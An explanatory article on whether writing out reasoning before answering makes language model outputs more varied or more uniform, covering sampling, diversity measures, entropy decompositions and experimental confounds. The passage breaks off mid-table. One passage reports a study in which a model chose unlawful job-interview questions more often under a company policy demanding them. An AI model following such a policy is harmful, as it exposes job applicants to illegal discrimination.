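# Does Reasoning Before Answering Make Language Models' Outputs More Varied or More Uniform?

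## How models reason before answering and how variety is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, producing its reply to a question one small piece at a time. Early models went straight to the reply. Many now write out their reasoning first, sometimes at a length of thousands of words, and several of the strongest commercial models no longer let users switch this off. Developers adopted reasoning because it makes replies to hard problems more accurate. Its effect on variety is less obvious. If a thousand people ask the same model for a metaphor, a short story or a view on a moral dilemma, they may all get different replies or nearly the same one, and reasoning first could make either outcome more likely.

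A reasoning trace, or trace for short, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, before giving that answer. A direct answer is one the model gives without first writing a trace.

### Sampling and temperature

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. That token joins the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many steps, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it:

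$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

The same prompt gives different outputs because the draws are random, and small differences grow as the text continues. If one run draws "thief" after "Time is a" and another draws "river", all the later probabilities differ, and the first run's next sentence will probably be about stealing rather than water.

A setting called temperature controls how even the draw is. With $u_l$ for the score of token $l$ and $t$ for the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

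$$p_l=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_k/t)}$$

Suppose "river" has probability 0.6, "thief" 0.3 and "weaver" 0.1 at $t=1$. The probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $t=0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $t=2$. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so raising it makes nonsense more likely along with unusual ideas. Two other settings therefore exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at $t=1$, a p of 0.9 excludes "weaver". Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p after finding that GPT-2 produced incoherent text when they sampled from all its tokens and repetitive text when they searched for the most likely output.

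Random sampling does not guarantee varied ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and collected 50 responses from each at temperature 1.0. The responses formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Raising the temperature to 2.0 and using a different filter on unlikely tokens removed some of the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. The sameness comes mostly from the probabilities the models have learned, so changing the sampling settings does little to reduce it.

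### From prompted reasoning to thinking modes

Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems, with the intermediate steps written out, before each new problem. One test question describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried but did not help small ones.

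Two of their control experiments bear on how reasoning could affect variety. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and also when it wrote the steps after the answer. The steps have to come first so that the probabilities the model computes for its answer depend on them. A different trace can therefore lead to a different answer. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without solved examples.

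Developers now train models to reason without any such prompt. They do this in post-training, after the model has first learned to predict text. Post-training commonly has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, including their reasoning traces. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, it attempts tasks that a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the openly released Olmo 3 models. The reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million examples with traces written by two other models, then some 200,000 preference pairs, then about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

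The problems that teach a model to reason tend to have definite answers. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), when Alibaba assembled the first set of reasoning examples for Qwen3, its family of open models, it discarded questions that it could not easily verify, including requests for general text generation. It also discarded questions that an earlier model could already answer without reasoning. The model then applies the habit it learned on mathematics, code and logic to poems and moral dilemmas.

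Qwen3 was also convenient for experiments because the same model can work with or without a trace. A thinking mode is a setting that makes a model write a trace before it answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a user switches Qwen3's thinking mode off, the software inserts an empty trace at the start of the reply, and the model goes straight to its answer because it has trained on such cases. Reasoning effort is a finer setting that controls how much a model reasons. OpenAI's guide for developers lists levels from "none" to "max", and different models accept different parts of the range. One company's levels do not correspond to another's, and the lowest level does not always turn reasoning off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that a Gemini 3 model still reasons a little at its "minimal" setting.

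The newest commercial models no longer have a setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none". Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much it thinks, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that at medium effort and above, asking for a direct answer in the prompt does not stop it from thinking. Developers have also lost control over temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs them to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives 1.0 as the only value that model accepts. Clean comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning therefore have to come from open models and from older or smaller commercial ones. Even in those comparisons, a direct answer from a model trained to reason is an imperfect baseline.

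### Four measures of the same outputs

Suppose a model responds to the metaphor prompt four times, writing "Time is a river" three times and "Time is a thief" once. How varied are these responses?

Shannon entropy starts by sorting outputs into classes. If $p_i$ is the share of outputs in class $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give an entropy of 0.81 bits. Four identical outputs would give 0 bits, and four different ones would give 2. The shares are an estimate of the model's answer distribution, the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to one prompt. Entropy suits multiple-choice questions, where it is clear which answers are the same. For stories, somebody has to decide which ones count as the same, and the result depends on that decision.

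Embeddings avoid the sorting. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1,\ldots,e_K$, Karouzos and colleagues take the mean distance over all pairs:

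$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

For simplicity, we treat the river and the thief as completely unrelated. Four outputs make six pairs, of which three match and three do not, so $D$ is 0.5.

The Vendi score expresses variety as a number of distinct outputs. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where a forest with one dominant tree and a few rare ones may have an "effective number of species" barely above one. The calculation puts the similarity of every pair into a $K\times K$ table, divides the table by $K$, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (numbers that here act as the sizes of independent groups) and computes

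$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

For the three rivers and the thief, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is 1.75, so the set is as varied as 1.75 completely different outputs. When classes have nothing in common, as here, the score gives the same information as entropy. It adds information when outputs are partly alike. If the river and the thief are assigned a similarity of 0.5, since both are short metaphors on one subject, the Vendi score falls to 1.58 and the mean distance falls to 0.25.

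Friedman and Dieng object that average distance levels off as variety grows. In a large sample, as the number of equally common metaphors goes from two to four to eight, the average distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88, while the Vendi score doubles each time. Karouzos and colleagues compute both measures from the same embeddings and caution that the two are expected to agree, so agreement is not independent confirmation.

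Used this way, all three measures concern semantic diversity, which is how much outputs to the same prompt differ in meaning. Lexical diversity concerns wording. The usual measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams. The example contains twelve two-word runs but only four distinct ones ("time is", "is a", "a river", "a thief"), which gives 0.33. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues instead divide by the number of distinct n-grams expected at that length.

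Wording and meaning can come apart completely. Here is a set with one image and four wordings:

- Time is a river.
- Hours flow past like water.
- The years run downstream.
- Our days drift along a current.

And here is one with four images in a single wording:

- Time is a river.
- Time is a thief.
- Time is a weaver.
- Time is a healer.

The table shows their scores alongside those of the first example. Two outputs again count as fully alike if they share an image and as unrelated if they do not. Real embeddings would give less extreme scores.

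| Measure | Three rivers, one thief | One image, four wordings | Four images, one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over images (bits) | 0.81 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 1.75 | 1 | 4 |
| Distinct two-word runs, as a share of all | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Lexical and semantic measures of variety can also disagree on real model outputs. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt from the Olmo 3 base model and from the finished reasoning model. Between the two, lexical diversity, which is based on words, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity, which is based on embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

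Embedding measures may also mislead. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) argue in *PLDiv* that the common ones reduce a whole set of outputs to one summary and may fail to distinguish a few tight clusters of near-duplicates from broad coverage. Karouzos and colleagues also use a classifier that judges whether one output implies or contradicts another. By that test, the reasoning model's stories still contradicted one another on balance, even though their embeddings had moved close together.

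### Two opposed expectations

There are good reasons to expect reasoning to make outputs more uniform. In arithmetic, reasoning is meant to bring every run to the same answer, whatever the first guess would have been. Training with checkable rewards strengthens the reasoning traces that reach that answer, and a model trained this way may treat an open question as though it also had a best answer. Asked for a metaphor, it might compare several and choose the safest every time. However, developers do not simply let the probabilities narrow during this training. The Qwen3 team held entropy steady or let it rise to keep the training stable.

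Reasoning could instead make outputs more varied. A model that answers directly must commit within a few tokens, which favors the most common continuation. A reasoning trace leaves room to list less obvious options before choosing. OpenAI's guide describes reasoning as helping a model "inspect alternatives" and consider several approaches. A long trace also contains many more random draws than a short reply, so two runs have more chances to diverge.

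Early results are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen3's stories more alike and Olmo 3.1's less alike, though both effects were mild. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which had models imitate individual survey respondents, thinking brought the spread of answers closer to the human one, most visibly for Gemma 4. Both expectations can also be right about a single model. Its trace may list five metaphors while its answer uses the river metaphor on every run, so the reader never sees the others.

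Much therefore depends on what a study counts as variety. The candidates are these:

- the spread of answers to one prompt, which divides into single-trace spread (how uncertain the answer still is after one particular trace) and across-trace spread (how much final answers vary when the model reasons afresh each time);
- the range of valid alternatives, as distinct from variety that consists of mistakes;
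- differences of content and style among stories and other open-ended writing;
- the survival of minority answers, those that a smaller share of people, or of a model's own samples, give;
- the agreement between different models, which may resemble one another however much each of them varies.

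## One reasoning trace compared with many

A model can be nearly certain of its answer at the end of every reasoning trace, whether the traces reach the same answer or different ones. A single trace looks much the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence of how much replies will vary when many people ask the same question. Some of the best-known evidence that reasoning makes models more uniform comes from single traces, so the relation between the spread of answers within one trace and the spread across traces needs to be stated exactly.

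### How the total divides

Let $Z$ be the trace that a model writes for some prompt, and $Y$ the answer that follows. The model writes trace $z$ with probability $p(z)$ and then gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y\mid z)$. Somebody who runs the model many times and records only the answers sees an average over traces:

$$p(y)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(y\mid z)$$

The entropy of this distribution, $H(Y)$, is the across-trace spread. To see how it divides, write $p(z,y)$ for $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)$ and replace $\log_2 p(y)$ with $\log_2 p(y\mid z)$ minus the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

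$$H(Y)=-\sum_{z,y}p(z,y)\log_2 p(y)=-\sum_{z,y}p(z,y)\log_2 p(y\mid z)+\sum_{z,y}p(z,y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y)}$$

Both sums on the right have standard names, conditional entropy and mutual information, so the result is

$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid Z)+I(Y;Z)$$

Single-trace spread is the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$, the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero when every trace leaves the same answer probabilities, and it grows as different traces lead more firmly to different answers. Because mutual information cannot be negative, average single-trace spread never exceeds across-trace spread.

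The identity does not include direct answers, which have their own distribution, with an entropy that may be higher or lower than $H(Y)$. Reasoning makes a model's answers more uniform if $H(Y)$ with reasoning is lower than the entropy of the direct answers. $H(Y\mid Z)$ is only part of $H(Y)$, so it will often be lower than the entropy of the direct answers even when $H(Y)$ equals that entropy.

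In the earlier example of a request for a metaphor about time, a model answering directly might choose the river 60% of the time, the thief 30% and the weaver 10%, which gives an entropy of 1.30 bits. The table shows four things that could happen when the same model reasons first. A "decisive" trace leaves no doubt about the answer.

| Traces and the answers they lead to | Single-trace spread (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Across-trace spread (bits) |
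|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with no influence on the answer, 60/30/10 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Decisive traces, 60/30/10 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Decisive traces, 90/9/1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Decisive traces, 40/30/20/10 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

When decisive traces split 60/30/10, users see the same variety as they would from direct answers, but the random choice happens in the trace instead of the answer. With a 90/9/1 split, reasoning removes more than half of the entropy, and the weaver metaphor almost disappears. In the last row, reasoning increases the total variety because some traces produce a fourth metaphor, time as a healer, that the model never gave when answering directly.

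A reader who sees only one trace, which ends with the model certain of the river, cannot tell which of the three decisive cases produced it. Even 16 traces may not be enough, because an answer that 1% of traces lead to has an 85% chance of not appearing in any of them.

Reasoning can widen the spread of answers in practice as well as in theory. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3 with thinking off answers only 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Its answers have 0 bits of entropy, compared with 6.64 for a uniform draw. The bias was weaker with thinking on, although none of the models sampled reliably in either mode. When direct answers are this concentrated, reasoning can hardly narrow the overall spread further.

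### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model as a judge to grade the output of another. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked whether judges do better when they first write a short explanation. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. Each judge scored responses from 1 to 9, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave every score at the point where it stated its verdict.

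Two simple ways to turn those probabilities into a grade are to take the mode or the mean. The mode is the most likely score, which is what a user sees when the software always picks the most probable token. The mean is the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with 0.3 and a 9 with 0.1, and gives another a 7 with 0.6, a 6 with 0.3 and a 5 with 0.1. Both responses have a mode of 7, but the first has a mean of 7.5 and the second 6.5. The mean reflects a slight preference that the mode leaves out, but only if the judge's probabilities are still spread across several scores when it states the score.

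The test items were pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench, with human labels identifying the better response. Judges picked the better response more accurately with the mean than with the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. With the mean, they were more accurate without reasoning than with it in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, two ways of scoring (one response at a time, or both in one prompt) and five sets of items. The advantage varied widely between judges. When they scored RewardBench responses one at a time, dropping the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

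Reasoning did narrow the probabilities. It reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores in this setting from .103 to .039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the original scale. The standard deviation also fell in every other comparison that Wang and colleagues report for GPT-4o and Llama, twelve in all. They attribute this to the model committing to "one instantiation of a reasoning trace" and conclude that reasoning collapses the spread of judgments.

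For a single trace, that conclusion is sound. But the study generated one trace per item, by taking the most probable token at every step, and so the .039 describes the doubt that remained after that particular trace. It leaves out whatever variation there would have been between traces. Variance divides in the same way as entropy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid Z)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z])$$

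The missing term is the variance of the average score from one trace to another. For the total standard deviation to stay at .103, the average score would need a standard deviation across traces of $\sqrt{.103^2-.039^2}$, or about .095, which is three quarters of a point on the scale from 1 to 9. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over many items. A judge whose explanation sometimes focuses on a response's errors and sometimes on its clarity could plausibly vary by that much. It might also vary far less, in which case reasoning would have made the scores more uniform. The study cannot settle this, and it lists combining many reasoning runs among the things it did not try. Its advice still holds for anyone who runs a judge once and wants its full range of scores.

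Reasoning helped all three smaller models in pairwise ranking, where the judge states which of two responses it prefers, even though it narrowed their probabilities. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. GPT-4o did better without one on the same items, scoring 90.5% against 88.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is hard enough for a small judge that the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the probabilities. Their most dramatic result is for Prometheus, whose accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% with reasoning to 33.4% without, but the lower score is worse than guessing, so something besides the missing explanation may have gone wrong.

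### Repeated traces

More recently, Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model wrote about 600 tokens of reasoning on average before giving its answer letter. In a subset of 40 questions, the entropy of the model's prediction at that letter averaged about 0.08 bits, and it was nearly zero in at least half of the responses.

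The answer letters varied a good deal between responses. On 139 of the 198 questions, the most common answer accounted for less than three quarters of the samples. The entropy on those questions was therefore at least 0.81 bits, the value for a three-to-one split and roughly ten times the average single-trace spread. This puts the model close to the decisive 60/30/10 case, since most of the variety was between traces.

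The model was just as certain of its answer when that answer went against the most common one. Bahuguna found that in the typical dissenting response, the model favored its chosen letter over the nearest alternative by odds of at least 780 million to one. He set the threshold for this test in advance and ran it on 69 questions held out of all earlier analysis. Correct responses were no more likely than incorrect ones to show a wide margin, so certainty did not help identify the right answer to a given question. Bahuguna also sampled a second small model, Llama-3-8B, but reports certainty at the answer letter only for Qwen. Neither model had special training in long reasoning. The study has no answers given without reasoning for comparison, so it shows where the variety lies but not whether reasoning increased or reduced it.

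In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compare one reasoning trace with many in models that answer questions about images. They ran four open models with and without a prompt to reason, on questions ranging from visual mathematics to cat and dog breeds. One measure of confidence was the probability of the answer's tokens after a single trace. Another was agreement, the share of ten fresh samples that gave the most common answer. Reasoning raised the token probabilities on every set of questions, whether the answer was right or wrong, but it did not systematically raise agreement.

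This is the most direct evidence so far that single-trace spread can shrink while across-trace spread does not. However, agreement is a coarse measure. It is 0.6 whether the four samples outside the majority all give one answer or give four different ones, so it could miss a loss of rare answers. Agreement is also limited as a sign of reliability, according to *TrAC* (2026), because a unanimous vote looks the same whether the answer is correct or the model repeats one error.

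Welch and colleagues also investigated why confidence rises. It appears to rise because a trace usually names its conclusion before the model formally answers, which makes the answer's tokens easy to predict. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. To test the effect of naming the answer early, the researchers hid every mention of the predicted answer in the trace and recomputed the token probabilities. They measured how well those probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.50 for direct answers and 0.14 with reasoning, but it rose to 0.48 when the mentions were hidden. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. A high answer probability at the end of a trace therefore mostly reflects the model having just written that answer in the trace.

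*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) found that thinking mode made outputs more variable in length and in overall probability, and that tokens in the reasoning trace were 1.15 to 1.73 times as hard to predict as tokens in the answer. Variable traces do not guarantee variable answers, though, because two traces may differ in every sentence and still reach the same conclusion.

### How an answer sharpens along a trace

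A trace can settle the answer gradually. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in 16 open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. They took one trace per question and, every 16 tokens, had the model finish the reasoning 16 times from that point. The final answers gave an estimate of the answer distribution at each stage. The entropy of this distribution starts as an estimate of across-trace spread, because continuations from before the first token are complete new traces. After the last token, it is the single-trace spread for the original trace.

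The identity constrains such curves. Averaged over all traces, the true entropy cannot rise from one stage to the next, because further text can only add information about the final answer. The total fall equals the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$. A steep average fall therefore indicates that traces lead to *different* answers. In the metaphor example, entropy falls by 1.30 bits when decisive traces split 60/30/10 and by only 0.52 bits when they split 90/9/1. If a model gives the same answer on every run, its entropy starts at zero and cannot fall. None of this applies if researchers cut a trace short and demand an immediate answer, since that changes the process they are measuring.

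In some models, the answer becomes settled quite suddenly. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that in a small Qwen3 thinking model, the entropy of the answer stays high for a while, with diverse answers still possible, and then collapses. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that the answer was typically settled within the first five steps. The pattern may not be general. Bahuguna cites work by Thoria and colleagues, who looked for a point after which token uncertainty no longer helped to predict failure and found one in only 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

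Entropy also doesn't show which answer is most likely. In one trace from *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, the leading answer changes from 12 to 18, which the entropy alone would not show. The same problem arises when comparing traces. Suppose half of a model's traces end with a 90% probability of 12 and the other half with a 90% probability of 18. Every trace ends with the same entropy, 0.47 bits, but the answers split evenly between 12 and 18, so the across-trace spread is 1 bit.

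The number of answers still in contention, averaged over a trace, varied more among traces from the same model on the same task (standard deviation 1.09) than between the 16 models (0.53). Each trace came from a different question, so the larger figure also reflects differences between questions. Raising the temperature kept more answers in contention and delayed the point at which one became dominant.

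A model can become more certain as it reasons but no more accurate. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the average gap between a model's token-level confidence and its accuracy widened from 0.186 at the start of the reasoning to 0.312 seven steps later. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that entropy can fall without the right answer becoming more probable. In the even split between 12 and 18, for example, half of the traces have become confident in a wrong answer if 18 is correct.

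Whether certainty and correctness rise together depends on how the model was trained. For each model, *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* reports the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the fall in entropy along a trace and the rise in the probability of the correct answer. For Gemma-2-2B on grade-school word problems, the correlation was −0.53 in the base model, trained only to predict text, and 0.52 in the version further trained to follow instructions.

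## Separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of training

Both versions of Gemma-2-2B wrote out their reasoning, so the difference between them came from training. Training also complicates any claim that reasoning makes outputs more uniform. Models that reason have usually been trained differently from models that answer directly, and that training may have narrowed their outputs whether or not they reason before answering. Users can get variety back by asking for direct answers if the reasoning narrows the outputs, but not if the training does.

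### Three ways to compare

Some studies compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly. This tells a customer which of two products gives more varied replies, but the models may differ in size, training data and training method as well as in whether they reason. Let $D(m,r)$ be the diversity of model $m$'s outputs, where $r$ is "on" if the model reasons and "off" if it answers directly. The difference between a reasoning model $A$ and another model $B$ then has two parts:

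$$D(A,\text{on})-D(B,\text{off})=\bigl[D(A,\text{on})-D(A,\text{off})\bigr]+\bigl[D(A,\text{off})-D(B,\text{off})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of reasoning in model $A$, and the second is the effect of everything else that separates the two models. A comparison between models gives only their sum, and the two can have opposite signs. The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues provides figures for all three terms. Averaged over its 15 tasks, semantic diversity was 0.117 for the reasoning model, 0.142 for the same model with its reasoning suppressed, and 0.107 for a sister model that answers directly. Reasoning therefore lowered diversity by 0.025, while the other differences between the models raised it by 0.035, leaving the reasoning model 0.010 more varied than its sister.

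Other studies switch a single model's thinking mode on and off. This removes the second bracket, because the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same. The comparison shows what happens when a user changes the mode, but it may not isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, because a developer may train the two modes on different examples. If the examples for direct answers all came from one source, the model could give uniform answers with thinking off because of those examples, not because the trace is missing.

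Researchers can also leave the settings alone and change only the prompt, asking the model either to reason or to answer at once. Welch and colleagues did this with their image questions. This method works on models with no thinking mode, including those with no special training in reasoning, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of the written steps. It is less informative about the long traces that reasoning training produces, and it depends on the model following the prompt.

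### Direct answers that contain reasoning

All of these comparisons need a condition in which the model answers directly, but models often reason without being asked. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition.

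They distinguish two ways of getting a direct answer. For a requested answer, the researcher asks for only the final answer but doesn't restrict what the model writes. For a forced answer, the researcher also writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room to reason. They ran 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download) under both conditions and with the prompt "Let's think step by step".

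On grade-school word problems, the models wrote long answers (more than 16 tokens) a third of the time even when told not to show any working under any circumstances. They did so 43% of the time when the request was milder, and every time when there was no instruction about working. Some long answers only restated the question, so length overstates the amount of reasoning. But in a sample of answers to the milder request, a judge model found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones and at most 1% of the short ones.

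The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured effect of reasoning. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its thinking mode off, was the most accurate model they tested on mathematics. On 398 competition problems, asking it to reason raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. Most of the gap comes from reasoning in the requested answers, 79% of which were long. If long answers are as accurate as reasoned ones and short answers are as accurate as forced ones, the gain over requested answers should be 21% of 16.0 points, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed.

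Ariel and colleagues measured accuracy, but unrequested reasoning also distorts measurements of variety, and in a less predictable way. When a model reasons on some prompts and not on others, the measured effect on variety shrinks in much the same way as the gain in accuracy. But a model may also reason in a share $w$ of its responses to the *same* prompt. Its answer distribution is then a mixture,

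$$p_{\text{requested}}(y)=(1-w)\,p_{\text{direct}}(y)+w\,p_{\text{reasoned}}(y)$$

and a mixture can be more varied than either of its parts. Suppose a model always compares time to a river when it answers directly and always to a thief when it reasons. Either way the entropy is 0 bits. If it reasons in half of its responses to a request for a direct answer, the requested answers split evenly between river and thief, with an entropy of 1 bit. Asking for reasoning would then seem to reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0, even though reasoning only replaced one fixed answer with another.

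Turning off the thinking mode does not solve the problem, because a model can still reason in its visible reply. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Thinking Inertia* with thinking off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off, and used a judge model to check the visible replies for explicit inference steps. The table gives the share of replies that contained such a step, first with thinking off and then with an added instruction to answer "without any reasoning".

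| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

How often a model reasons visibly with thinking off depends on the type of question, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B did so on 87% of a set of multiple-choice questions. When they rewrote the questions, the figure fell to 37% for the yes-or-no versions and was 90% for the open-ended ones. Turning thinking off is therefore least reliable at preventing visible reasoning when a model has to construct its own answer. The open-ended questions were mathematics problems, though, and a model may be less likely to show its working when the task is to write a poem.

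Stronger measures also have drawbacks. On open-ended questions, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average. When Lei and colleagues instead began the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, four models' average accuracy on those questions fell from 84% with thinking off to 33%. Some models answered and then explained or revised the answer, and some reasoned inside the box. Ariel and colleagues also found that starting a reply and cutting it short can change how some models answer, so removing the reasoning is not the only difference between a forced answer and an ordinary one. If forced answers vary more, some of that variety may come from mistakes.

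With commercial models that always reason, researchers cannot choose between these imperfect options. AWS's *Extended thinking* says developers cannot write the start of Claude's reply while thinking is on, which rules out the forced answer. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* offers a setting that turns off only the up-front thinking. According to Anthropic, that model also determines how much to think about each request, so two prompts may get very different amounts of reasoning even when thinking is on for both.

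### When temperature changes too

Many thinking modes restrict temperature, which is an especially serious confound in a study of variety. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether models comply with US employment law when choosing job interview questions. Each model picked 25 questions from a bank of 200, 50 of which were unlawful. A smaller experiment varied the thinking setting of three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B ran at temperature 0 throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature 0 without thinking but at 1 with it, because its thinking mode required a temperature of 1.

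When the prompt included a company policy that called for unlawful questions, Sonnet chose such questions 14.5% of the time without thinking, 17.3% with a small thinking budget and 22.8% with a large one. Nghiem and colleagues point out that the first increase mixes the effect of thinking with the effect of temperature. Both thinking runs used temperature 1, so temperature can't explain the second increase. They also warn that Gemini may have reasoned even with thinking "off", because that setting only requested minimal reasoning.

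Temperature mattered little in that study because the outcome was an average rate, but the same settings would make a measure of spread badly misleading. For example, the model that chooses the river, the thief and the weaver with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1 has an entropy of 1.30 bits. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the model chooses the river every time and its entropy is 0 bits. If a provider allows temperature 0 only with thinking off, a study that uses temperature 0 without thinking and temperature 1 with thinking will find 1.30 bits more entropy with thinking, even if thinking has no effect on the answer.

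A researcher may not notice that a model isn't using the temperature they requested. According to NVIDIA, most of OpenAI's reasoning models reject a request that sets the temperature, so the researcher sees an error. But OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. A program that sets the temperature to 0 will run normally and return samples drawn at some other temperature. Comparing variety with and without reasoning requires the same known temperature in both modes, which in practice usually means using an open model.

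### Following Olmo 3 through training

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to separate training from reasoning, and it avoids several of these problems. The developer of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every stage of post-training. The researchers could therefore measure diversity at each stage rather than only in the finished product. They used 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion weights and all descended from one base model:

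- the base model itself, trained only to predict text;
- three checkpoints from the Think line, which learns to write traces, one each after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning;
- three from the Instruct line, which goes through the same kinds of training but learns to answer directly;
- six RL-Zero models, which skip the first two stages and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

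The 15 tasks cover summarization, programming, mathematics and other reasoning, following instructions, story writing, and questions on which people's values differ. Every model produced 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6. The Think models wrote a new trace for each output, and the researchers removed the traces before scoring. The scores therefore reflect what the previous section called the across-trace spread of the final answers.

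The next table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
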